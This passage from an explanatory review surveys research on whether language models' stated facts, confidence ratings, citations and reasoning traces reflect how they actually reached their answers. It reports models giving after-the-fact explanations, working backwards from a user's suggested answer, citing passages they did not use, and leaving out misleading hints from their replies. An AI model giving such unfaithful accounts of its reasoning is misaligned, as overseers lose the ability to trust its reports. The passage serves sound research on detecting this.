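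If 75% of the lists were faulty, the program would reject most of the wrong answers, but also two thirds of the right ones. Of the remaining answers, 59% would still be wrong, whatever the share of faulty lists. A list without faults is therefore not enough reason to trust an answer to a question this hard.

### When to reject, rerun or refer

Whether to reject an answer depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth b to the user and a wrong one costs c, giving the answer is better than giving none when the chance that it is right is more than

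c / (b + c).

If b and c are equal, the threshold is 50%. With the rates above, the program should then give only the EntityQuestions answers with clean lists and reject every SimpleQA-Verified answer. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 75%, and the program should reject even the EntityQuestions answers with clean lists.

In the simulation, rerunning the question until the model produces a list with no faulty statements gains about three points over a random trace. It would also require a search for every fact in every attempt. The gain on Ye and Durrett's synthetic task was 22 points, but the conditions were much easier because the text contained every relevant fact and the program could check each explanation exactly. A rerun is more promising if the model gets something it lacked the first time, such as a search result or a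 correction to the false statement.

Sending doubtful answers to a person makes better use of the warning. In the EntityQuestions example, a person who reviewed the 400 answers with faulty lists would find 271 errors, compared with about 178 in 400 answers chosen at random. The reviewer can also start with the failed statement and use the removal test to see whether the answer depends on it.

If the person has time for only 100 of the 400 answers, they need a score to choose which ones to check, because a label of clean or faulty doesn't help them choose. The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how sure it is of each answer.

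### Facts first, then doubts

Listing facts can affect how confident a model is. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 list the facts a question needed, name their sources, reason from them and then answer. They measured calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. For N answers in groups B₁ to B_M, the *expected calibration error* is

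ECE = (1/N) × Σ |Bₘ| × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in group m.

On questions about general knowledge and everyday reasoning, the method reduced this error from 30.3 to 22.8 points. The confidence scores came from the probabilities the model gave to its words. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave the largest calibration errors.

Within a group, too much confidence in wrong answers can cancel out too little confidence in right ones, so the researchers also used a measure that scores right and wrong answers separately. The full method lowered the score from 54.6 to 47.0 (lower is better), but asking only for facts, without sources or reflection, raised it to 72.3. Listing facts may therefore make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

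The full method also prompted the model to express doubts, as in "False. There will need to be further research." The model did so in 8.8% of its answers, and those were right 25% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which counted replies as wrong when the model declined to choose an answer.

The doubts also helped decide when to search. Giving the model outside information on the questions it had expressed doubts about improved its accuracy by 68%, compared with 15% when the same number of questions were chosen at random. GPT-3 is now a very old model, though Zhao and colleagues also found better calibration with three small open models from the same period.

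### Asking the model how sure it is

In an early study of self-assessment, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed an Anthropic model its own answers one at a time, asked whether each was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as a confidence score. The score separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. It was well calibrated when the prompt included 20 examples, but without examples it was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%.

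Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. A model trained only on trivia could partly predict its success on other tasks, but its predictions on those tasks were often badly calibrated.

Later studies mostly ask for a number, and they disagree about whether such a rating is useful at all. Many report an AUROC, the measure used earlier for IUQ. Here it is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

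Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models on 100 trivia questions. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for four other models, so those models were more confident when they were wrong.

### Why the confidence results conflict

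Much of the difference comes from the questions. Meyer and colleagues used ordinary trivia, and the two models made only nine and eight errors, so a few more confident mistakes would have lowered the scores considerably. Half of Mason and Anand's 200 questions had no answer, such as those about invented people and future events, and the right response was to decline. A model that correctly declines may give a low rating because it has no answer to be confident in, and this would push the AUROC below 0.5.

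The models differed too. Mason and Anand used models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of about that size report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

Larger models can also be confident in wrong answers when a task is misleading. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged a writer's age and tended to treat the style of a passage as evidence. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Having a person review only the low-confidence answers would therefore have been a poor way to catch errors.

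Separating calibration from ranking resolves some of the conflict. If a model rates every right answer at 98% and every wrong one at 85%, its AUROC is a perfect 1, although its confidence in the wrong answers is far too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to rate their answers from 0 to 100. The models gave 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) a rating of at least 80. A rating of 80 is therefore not enough to trust an answer, but this result doesn't show whether right answers were rated even higher. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, which leaves little room to tell them apart, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

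A model's confidence rating may also reflect something other than the chance that its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that ratings were better at predicting whether a model would later stand by an answer than whether the answer was correct. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. To reduce this overconfidence, a user can paste the model's answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion.

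The wording of the request also affects the ratings. When Meyer and colleagues had the same answers rated using differently worded but equivalent prompts, the ratings of 4–9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Anyone who plans to rely on ratings should first test them, using the same prompt, on similar questions with known answers.

Ratings also seem to work less well for single facts than for whole answers. In a small test of 100 claims from biographies, Meyer and colleagues found that supported claims had only modestly higher ratings than contradicted ones. A reader therefore can't safely skip checking the statements that the model marks as certain.

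### What internal signals add

Mason and Anand argue that the text of an answer is never enough to establish whether the answer is true. They prove that a checker who sees only the text, and lacks the resources to verify it, cannot tell a true answer from a plausible invention. The proof assumes that the two look the same to the checker. A list of facts is useful because verification then takes less work, so the assumption holds less often.

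Their alternative is *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token. They compared it with a simpler signal, response length, using each to choose which responses to verify. The program replaced any invention it found with a refusal to answer.

| Share of responses verified | Accuracy, chosen by length | Accuracy, chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 75.8% |
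| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy did better at every level, but only by 2.5 to 3.9 points, and many companies don't give users the probabilities needed to calculate it. It also failed on citations, because the models invented references fluently and with little uncertainty, which made the invented ones look safer than the real ones. Looking up whether a reference exists works better.

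### Asking a stronger model

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) found that models had no consistent advantage in judging their own answers. The researchers trained two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, to predict whether answers to exam questions were right. Qwen judged Llama's answers correctly 84.4% of the time, while Llama judged its own correctly 80.7% of the time. Qwen was also better at the exam, which probably explains the difference. When shown only the questions, the two models predicted Llama's success about equally well.

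The pattern was similar among five small models without special training. They judged their own answers with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.79, which is better than guessing. But the strongest judge, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the other four models' answers and only 0.79 on its own.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to judge answers, using records of which answers eight models had got right and wrong. The judge learned from the question, the answer and how the model had phrased it. It did better than judges trained on a single model's record, and better than the much larger Llama 3 70B's confidence in its own answers. When the system could decline questions but had to keep errors to at most 5% of the answers it gave, using the judge let it answer 30% more questions than using Llama's confidence did.

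The judge worked less well on new kinds of questions than with new models. After training on exam questions, it still ranked trivia answers well, but its calibration error was 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 for a judge trained on trivia. Adjusting its scores with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 3.1.

### Comparing the signals

A check for false statements can go on the same scale as these scores. For a yes-or-no warning, the AUROC is

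½ × (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged).

In the table, the figures for false statements come from this formula.

| Signal | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Statement false to a supplied text (Ye and Durrett) | Synthetic, answer first | 0.90 |
| Statement false to a supplied text (Ye and Durrett) | Adversarial HotpotQA, explanation first | 0.74 |
| False fact in the reasoning, if 40% of traces are faulty (*Thinking to Recall*) | EntityQuestions | 0.69 |
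| False fact in the reasoning, if 40% of traces are faulty (*Thinking to Recall*) | SimpleQA-Verified | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence (Meyer and colleagues) | 100 trivia questions | 0.94–0.96 |
| Stated confidence (Mason and Anand) | 200 questions, half without an answer | 0.28–0.36 |
| Judge trained on eight models' records (Xiao and colleagues) | Exam questions | 0.87–0.89 |

The questions and models differ too much for this to be a ranking. A yes-or-no warning is also at a disadvantage because it can't distinguish between two answers it flags. Still, the figures for facts recalled from memory are low enough that a program with thousands of answers to sort shouldn't rely on false statements alone. Combining the signals may help, since Ye and Durrett's calibrator did better with both the explanation score and the model's probabilities than with the probabilities alone.

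## Testing whether the stated facts and sources were the ones used

A hard question can cause a model to both state false facts and answer wrongly, even if those facts didn't lead to the answer. To test whether a stated fact led to an answer, researchers therefore change the fact and see whether the answer changes.

### Three places to change a fact

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then answers "Austin". A researcher can change the fact about Texas in the text, in the model's internal calculations or in its weights.

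Editing the text takes three steps:

1. Stop the model after the statement.
2. Change "Texas" to "California".
3. Let the model continue from the edited text.

If the model now answers "Sacramento", the statement can influence the answer. But the model may only be making its answer fit the edited statement, which wouldn't show how it reached "Austin" before the edit. If it still answers "Austin", it may have ignored the statement or recalled Texas from its weights despite the edit.

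*Activation patching* leaves the text alone and changes the *activations*, the numbers a model calculates for each token as it reads and writes:

1. Ask the model the same question about Oakland, and record its activations where it writes "California".
2. Run the Dallas question again, and put the recorded activations in place of those at "Texas".
3. Let the model continue. The text still contains the word "Texas".

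An answer of "Sacramento" is now stronger evidence, because the patch changes the model's internal version of the fact without changing the words. An answer of "Austin" could mean that the model reached the answer another way, or that the patch missed some of the places where the model holds the fact.

*Unlearning* changes the weights:

1. Train the model briefly to make the statement about Texas less probable.
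2. Check that it still answers unrelated questions as before.
3. Ask the original question again, without the list.

If the model's answer changes after training meant to remove a fact, this suggests that the original answer depended on that fact. If the answer stays the same, the training may not have removed the fact, the model may have another way to reach the answer, or it may never have used the fact.

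In the most convincing tests, researchers predict the new answer. Almost any damage to a model can stop it from answering "Austin", but damage alone is unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento".

### Editing the text

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns a list into an answer, so every edit to the list has exactly one correct result. In one task, the model grades a chemistry student. It marks six to eight statements about the student's work as true or false, each worth a number of points, and gives the total. If the researchers flip one mark, the correct total changes by a known amount. In the other tasks, the model judges a claim from the answers to yes-or-no questions, checks a statement with a database query, or predicts a program's output from a record of its variables.

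The researchers first measured how often the model's answer followed from its own list. For N cases, with m for the list, y for the answer and C for the rule, this is

F_ID = (1/N) × Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ],

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. They then edited the list and let the model answer again. The stricter score, F_Strong, counts a case only if the first answer followed from the original list and the second from the edited one. The table gives averages for 12 open models, which answered without a separate reasoning trace.

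| Task | Answer follows from the model's own list | Answer also follows from the edited list |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% |
| Judging claims from sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 23% |

On the program task, half of the answers that had matched the model's own list failed the stricter test. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, dropped the most, from 74% to 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models work out the output directly from the program, which is still in the prompt. On the grading task, where a model needs the marks to calculate the total, the same model fell only from 83% to 70%. So a list seems to matter most when the model can't easily get the answer without it. It may matter very little for a question like the one about Dallas, which a large model can answer at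 once.

The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. So if someone corrects a false statement in a list, the model may still keep the wrong answer.

Telling the model to rely on its list did not help consistently. When the prompt told Qwen3-8B to treat the list as the ultimate truth, its strict score rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on judging claims. Training the model on examples in which the answer followed the edits raised the grading score to 73%. On judging claims, the same training raised the share of answers that matched the model's own list from 72% to 93%. The strict score there stayed at about 30%, so a model can become more consistent with its list without relying on it more.

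The most effective remedy was to have the model pass its list to a program that applied the rule. This reduced the gap between the two scores to less than three points in most cases. Part of the original gap therefore came from models having trouble applying the rule rather than ignoring the list. Using the program also ensures that the answer depends on the list. A solver that derives an answer from stated facts would do the same, provided the facts can be translated into logical form without losing their meaning.

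### Replacing the activations at a stated step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text editing with activation patching on the same questions. They used made-up names, so the models couldn't know any of the answers from training. A simplified example has four facts:

- The friend of Blick is Grunkum.
- The teacher of Grunkum is Tavo.
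- The friend of Morda is Zelp.
- The teacher of Zelp is Rindle.

For example, if Blick's friend is Grunkum and Grunkum's teacher is Tavo, a model asked for the teacher of Blick's friend should write "Step 1: Grunkum" and answer "Tavo". The researchers also ran a version in which Blick's friend was Zelp, whose teacher was Rindle. They recorded the model's activations where it wrote "Zelp" and put them in place of those at "Grunkum" in the first version. They counted the answer as depending on a step only if the model then answered "Rindle". The real questions needed two to six steps and included irrelevant facts.

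These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Change | How often the model gave the predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations at the stated step | 76.9% |
| Put the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Replace the activations at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edit the text of the stated step | 88.2% |

The random position controls for disturbances unrelated to the step. The 83% is an approximate ceiling, because changing the original fact should always change the answer if patching works perfectly. The paper reports the effect of the stated steps as about 96% of this ceiling, though 76.9 divided by 83 is 93%. Either way, the answers depended on most of the stated steps.

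A model calculates its activations in a series of layers, and the result depends on which layer the researchers patch. The 76.9% figure comes from patching layer 8 of 36. By layer 20, patching had no effect, presumably because the model had already transferred the relevant information from the step to the later text. In the earliest layers, replacing the activations is close to replacing the word itself, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane chose a later layer for their main result.

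The researchers conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. In a direct comparison, 111 steps changed the answer only when they edited the text, and 14 only when they patched the activations. The gap was largest on the easiest questions, at 20 percentage points for two-step questions and 7 for six-step ones. But text editing also scored above the ceiling for patching, so some of the gap may come from patches that didn't fully replace the fact. The 88.2% is best read as an upper limit.

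The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less. Patching changed its answer as predicted in 54.8% of cases. The rate fell from 68% on two-step questions to 30% on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. Also, only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs were usable, because the rest had a wrong answer or the wrong format.

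The made-up names made faithful steps more likely, because a model can't answer from memory about Blick, which wasn't in its training data. The results don't show how often a model uses the facts it lists about Dallas, which appears in that data many times.

### When the statements come after the answer

Statements written after an answer cannot have caused it, so editing them or patching their activations cannot show how the model reached it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane confirmed that patching after the model had answered changed none of the answers. To test a list written after the answer, researchers have to find out whether the same facts were active inside the model while it produced the answer, or whether the answer depends on knowledge of those facts stored in the weights.

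The experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" is evidence of the first kind. The model completed the sentence without first writing "Texas", so the intermediate fact existed only in its activations. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the units for "capital", which left those for Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed the units that favour naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something else. The model therefore represented the state and the request for a capital partly separately, as the two-line list about Dallas implies.

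A medical example from the same study shows that a reason given after an answer can be faithful. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances", then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but units for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those units, Claude suggested checking for decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. Units for those disorders had also been active.

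Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, described earlier, was not faithful. When the researchers traced the conversation in which Claude gave it, they found the same parallel paths as when Claude was given only the sum. Both this explanation and the one about preeclampsia sound reasonable, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that only the preeclampsia explanation matched what the model had done.

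Even when a model writes its working first, the working can be an after-the-fact justification. In another example, Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4. Claude worked backwards from the user's answer, divided 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the working changed to match. Editing the 0.8 might well have changed the final answer, but it wouldn't have shown that the number came from the user.

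The researchers chose these case studies because their method worked on them, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. They also suppressed units far below their normal levels, which can have effects that would not occur in normal use.

### Removing a fact from the weights

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used unlearning on a larger scale. In their method, FUR, a model writes a reasoning trace, which the researchers split into sentences. For each sentence, they train the original model to make that sentence's content words less probable, changing only a group of weights that earlier research had linked to stored facts. They then ask the altered model the question again and have it answer without writing any reasoning.

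The test therefore works for lists written either before or after an answer. The model has no reasoning in its context when it answers, so a change in the answer can't come from rereading an altered text.

The researchers use two scores. The hard score, for a whole trace, is 1 if removing at least one of its sentences changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft score, for sentence i, is the drop in the probability of the original answer y:

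FF-SOFT(i) = p(y | original model) − p(y | model without sentence i).

For example, if removing "Dallas is in Texas" lowers the probability of "Austin" from 0.9 to 0.3, that sentence scores 0.6.

Tutek and colleagues tested four small open models on up to 250 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA cover school science. In Sports, the model judges whether statements about athletes are plausible, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several facts. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way with and without reasoning, because a different answer might mean it had used a different method.

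In another test, which used text editing, GPT-4o mini put a mistake into one step of the trace. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of traces for which unlearning changed the answer, and the second is the percentage for which text editing did.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
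| Mistral 7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning changed more answers than text editing in 12 of the 16 comparisons, so text editing seems to understate faithfulness here, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that it overstates faithfulness. The results probably differ because Tutek and colleagues asked about general knowledge, so a model could recall the right fact from its weights even when the text contained a mistake. The models that read about Blick and Grunkum had no such knowledge. Unlearning also has several chances to change each answer, one for every sentence in the trace.

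A positive result can still be a side effect of altering the model. To check, the researchers asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set and found that, on average, 95–99% of its answers stayed the same. But the traces had about five sentences each. If removing one sentence changes 4% of unrelated answers, and the effects are independent, removing five sentences one at a time would change an unrelated answer at least once for about 18% of traces. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, the same calculation gives about 20%, compared with a measured 31%. Side effects could therefore account for a good part of the lowest scores, but not of the highest.

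The hard score also counts sentences that simply state the answer. In one of the researchers' examples, removing such a sentence unsurprisingly lowered the answer's probability, but that doesn't show whether the model used the facts that came before it. The soft scores for individual sentences are more informative because they can show that a background fact also mattered.

Negative results are harder to interpret, so Tutek and colleagues treat their percentages as a lower limit on how many traces are faithful. The more thoroughly they removed a sentence, the more often the answer changed (a correlation of 0.935). Better unlearning might therefore reveal more faithful traces, though it might also damage the model more.

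People could not reliably pick out the sentences that mattered. When participants rated how well each sentence supported the answer, their ratings correlated with the soft scores at only 0.15. The correlation rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences whose removal made the original answer more likely.

### Whether a cited source was the source

A source that a model cites can support a fact without being where the model got it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced what the model wrote. They use *post-rationalization* to mean answering from memory and then citing a document that agrees. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), people assume that models' citations are faithful, but nobody has verified this.

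Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to give answers with citations. The model answered each question from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage. Adding those two words doesn't make the passage evidence for a claim about penguins, so a model that cites its real source shouldn't switch to citing that passage.

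The model cited the other passage for the phrase in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the new answer contained the same phrase, about two thirds of the total.

The test measures how often a few added words attract a citation. The paper's summary describes the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but this isn't the share of unfaithful citations in normal use. A model whose citations move so easily is probably choosing them by matching words, but it may still have taken the answer from the passage it first cited.

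Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

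The control measures how often the model cites the other passage when nobody has added anything to it. For a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited, this is zero, so any citation after the addition is due to the added words. For a passage that the model had already cited for something else, the control is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, so a high score there may mean only that the model kept citing the passage.

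With uncited relevant passages, the added words moved 14% and 15% of citations on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third set, and 3% on questions based on other web pages. The control is zero in this condition, so it doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 57%. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of choosing the words.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None had significantly more faithful citations than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. The rewards depended mainly on the final answer, so citing the wrong passage did not lower them. The study could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points.

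Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of both studies. Their prompt told the model to use the numbered passages, and the edited cartoon summary did contain the words about Ledger, so the model may have cited it because it was following the prompt.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether answers came from the retrieved passages or from the model's memory. They picked a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it gave the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

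Memory accounted for 1.2% of such claims in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% in the largest of the five tested (14 billion parameters), and 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, although no passage now contained the value the model gave.

The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that used the original passage may still reject an absurd date in the edited one, so the method can wrongly count a claim as coming from memory. An early version of the test also left the original value in passage titles, such as "2016 Summer Olympics", which roughly doubled the measured rates.

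A model that knows a fact doesn't necessarily answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the claims without any passages, but when given an edited passage, it followed the passage on 191 of them. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave the value from the passage but also stated the value it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong, which is more useful than giving the passage's value alone.

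Abbas and colleagues also found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim could not identify which claims came from the answering model's memory. With the edited passages, this was partly a failure of the small model, since a better one should have detected that the passage contradicted the claim. In normal use, even a perfect checker would have this problem, because when the passage and the answering model's memory agree, the passage supports the claim whichever of them it came from.

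Where a claim came from matters most when the documents change. If a company updates a price in its files, an assistant that answers from memory may keep giving the old price while citing the updated file.

### Asking the model for its source

A user can also simply ask whether an answer came from a document or from the model's own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a question, and then asked where the answer had come from. The prompt told the models to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with what they knew. With the question "What is the capital of France?", the expected results were:

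| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

To test whether a model identifies its source by rereading the document and looking for the answer in it, the researchers waited until the model had answered "Tokyo" and then removed the document or replaced it with the sentence about Canada. All four models still reported the document as their source every time. They could quote the new document when asked, so the replacement had worked. In the reverse test, the model had answered "Paris" from memory, and inserting a document that named Paris never changed its report.

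This happens because a model stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache and uses them when it processes later tokens. The numbers for a word depend on the text before it, so the model stores different numbers for "What is the capital of France?" after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow.

Afendulev and colleagues paired conversations that had the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the stored numbers for the question and answer from one conversation into the other, then asked the model for the answer's source. After the copying, for example, a model that had read only about snow reported that "Paris" came from the document. The reported source matched the conversation the numbers came from in every pair, in both directions and on all four models. Copying from a conversation with the same kind of document did not change the reported source. With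 real Wikipedia paragraphs, the reported source matched the copied conversation in 97–100% of cases.

The copied numbers caused the new report, since only they changed while the visible words and the document stayed the same. The result is also evidence that the model doesn't infer the source afterwards by comparing the answer with the information it has.

The reports could still be inaccurate, just as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature even if it is always five degrees too high. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report, so that they could attribute any change to their intervention. Most conversations met this condition (92–100%, or 81–82% for one model with irrelevant documents), but the 100% success rate doesn't cover the rest.

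The expected report is also not always known to be true. If the document and the model's memory both contain "Paris", the answer could have come from either. The stored numbers may record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it, and the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

A further experiment found that changing the stored numbers often changed which source the models used. The researchers calculated the average difference in these numbers between conversations with supporting and irrelevant documents, then added or subtracted it while the model was answering. When the prompt told the models to use the document, steering them towards memory switched 71% of answers from the document's value to the remembered one in OLMo-3-7B and 51% in Qwen3-8B. When the prompt favoured memory, steering them towards the document switched 85% and 73%.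 Random changes of the same size switched at most 4% of answers, except in OLMo-3-7B's test of steering towards the document, where they switched 24%.

To measure how accurate the reports are, researchers would need independent evidence of where each answer came from. For instance, they could ask a model for its source, then replace the value in the document and see whether the answer changes. If the model reported the document as its source but its answer stays the same, the report was probably false, unless the model rejected the new value as implausible.

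## Finding influences that the statements leave out

The tests in the previous section start from something the model wrote, so they can't find an influence missing from its list. Suppose a user writes, "I think it's Houston, but what is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The model answers "Houston" and lists two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and Houston is the capital of Texas. If the model would have answered "Austin" without the user's remark, the remark changed the answer but isn't in the list.

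### The hint test

To look for omissions of this kind, researchers plant the influence themselves:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again in a new conversation, with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the answer in the cue, check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer shifted models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning.

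Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied the test to explanations written after the answer. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence reporting that a domain expert had chosen option X, which was always wrong. The effect of the cue is

P(model answers X | cue) − P(model answers X | no cue).

The subtraction is needed because the models chose X about 22% of the time even without the cue. The cue raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models. When Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen X, three of the four tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

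Reasoning traces mention hints more often. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and leaked information. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion 54% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 36%.

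Comparisons between studies need care because the measured rate depends on who or what decides whether a trace "acknowledges" a hint. Young graded the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

### What the trace mentions and the reply omits

A list of facts normally appears in the visible reply, and a reader may never open the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), also by Young, compares the reply with the trace for 10,506 answers that matched a misleading hint. Young searched both for words such as "professor" or "leaked".

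| | Reply mentions the hint | Reply omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Two thirds of the replies left out the hint, although most of the traces mentioned it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best record in *Lie to Me*, where the graders read the reasoning. Here, it mentioned the hint in the trace but omitted it from the reply in 92.5% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

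These counts are rough. Traces are much longer than replies, so they have more chances to contain a keyword, and words on Young's list such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons. Young also counted every answer that matched the hint's wrong option, including any that the model would have given without the hint. Still, for a user who suspects a hidden influence and can open the trace, it is the best place to look first.

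### Whether silence proves unfaithfulness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model produces an answer through a huge number of parallel calculations, so no short text could mention everything that contributed. An explanation might leave out the hint and still describe other contributions accurately.

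They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the explanations for hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. They then ran three experiments to find out whether the explanations that omitted the hint were as uninformative as the test implies.

In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to check whether the explanation affected the answer at all. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in the most favourable one. They also used unlearning, described in the previous section, on explanations from Llama 3.2 3B. Half or more of the explanations they could test contained at least one sentence that mattered.

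Another experiment gave the models more chances to mention the hint. The researchers sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those that followed the hint. If n responses followed it and c of those mentioned it, the chance that a random set of k contains at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 explanations, though it stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares marking an option, it hardly rose at all.

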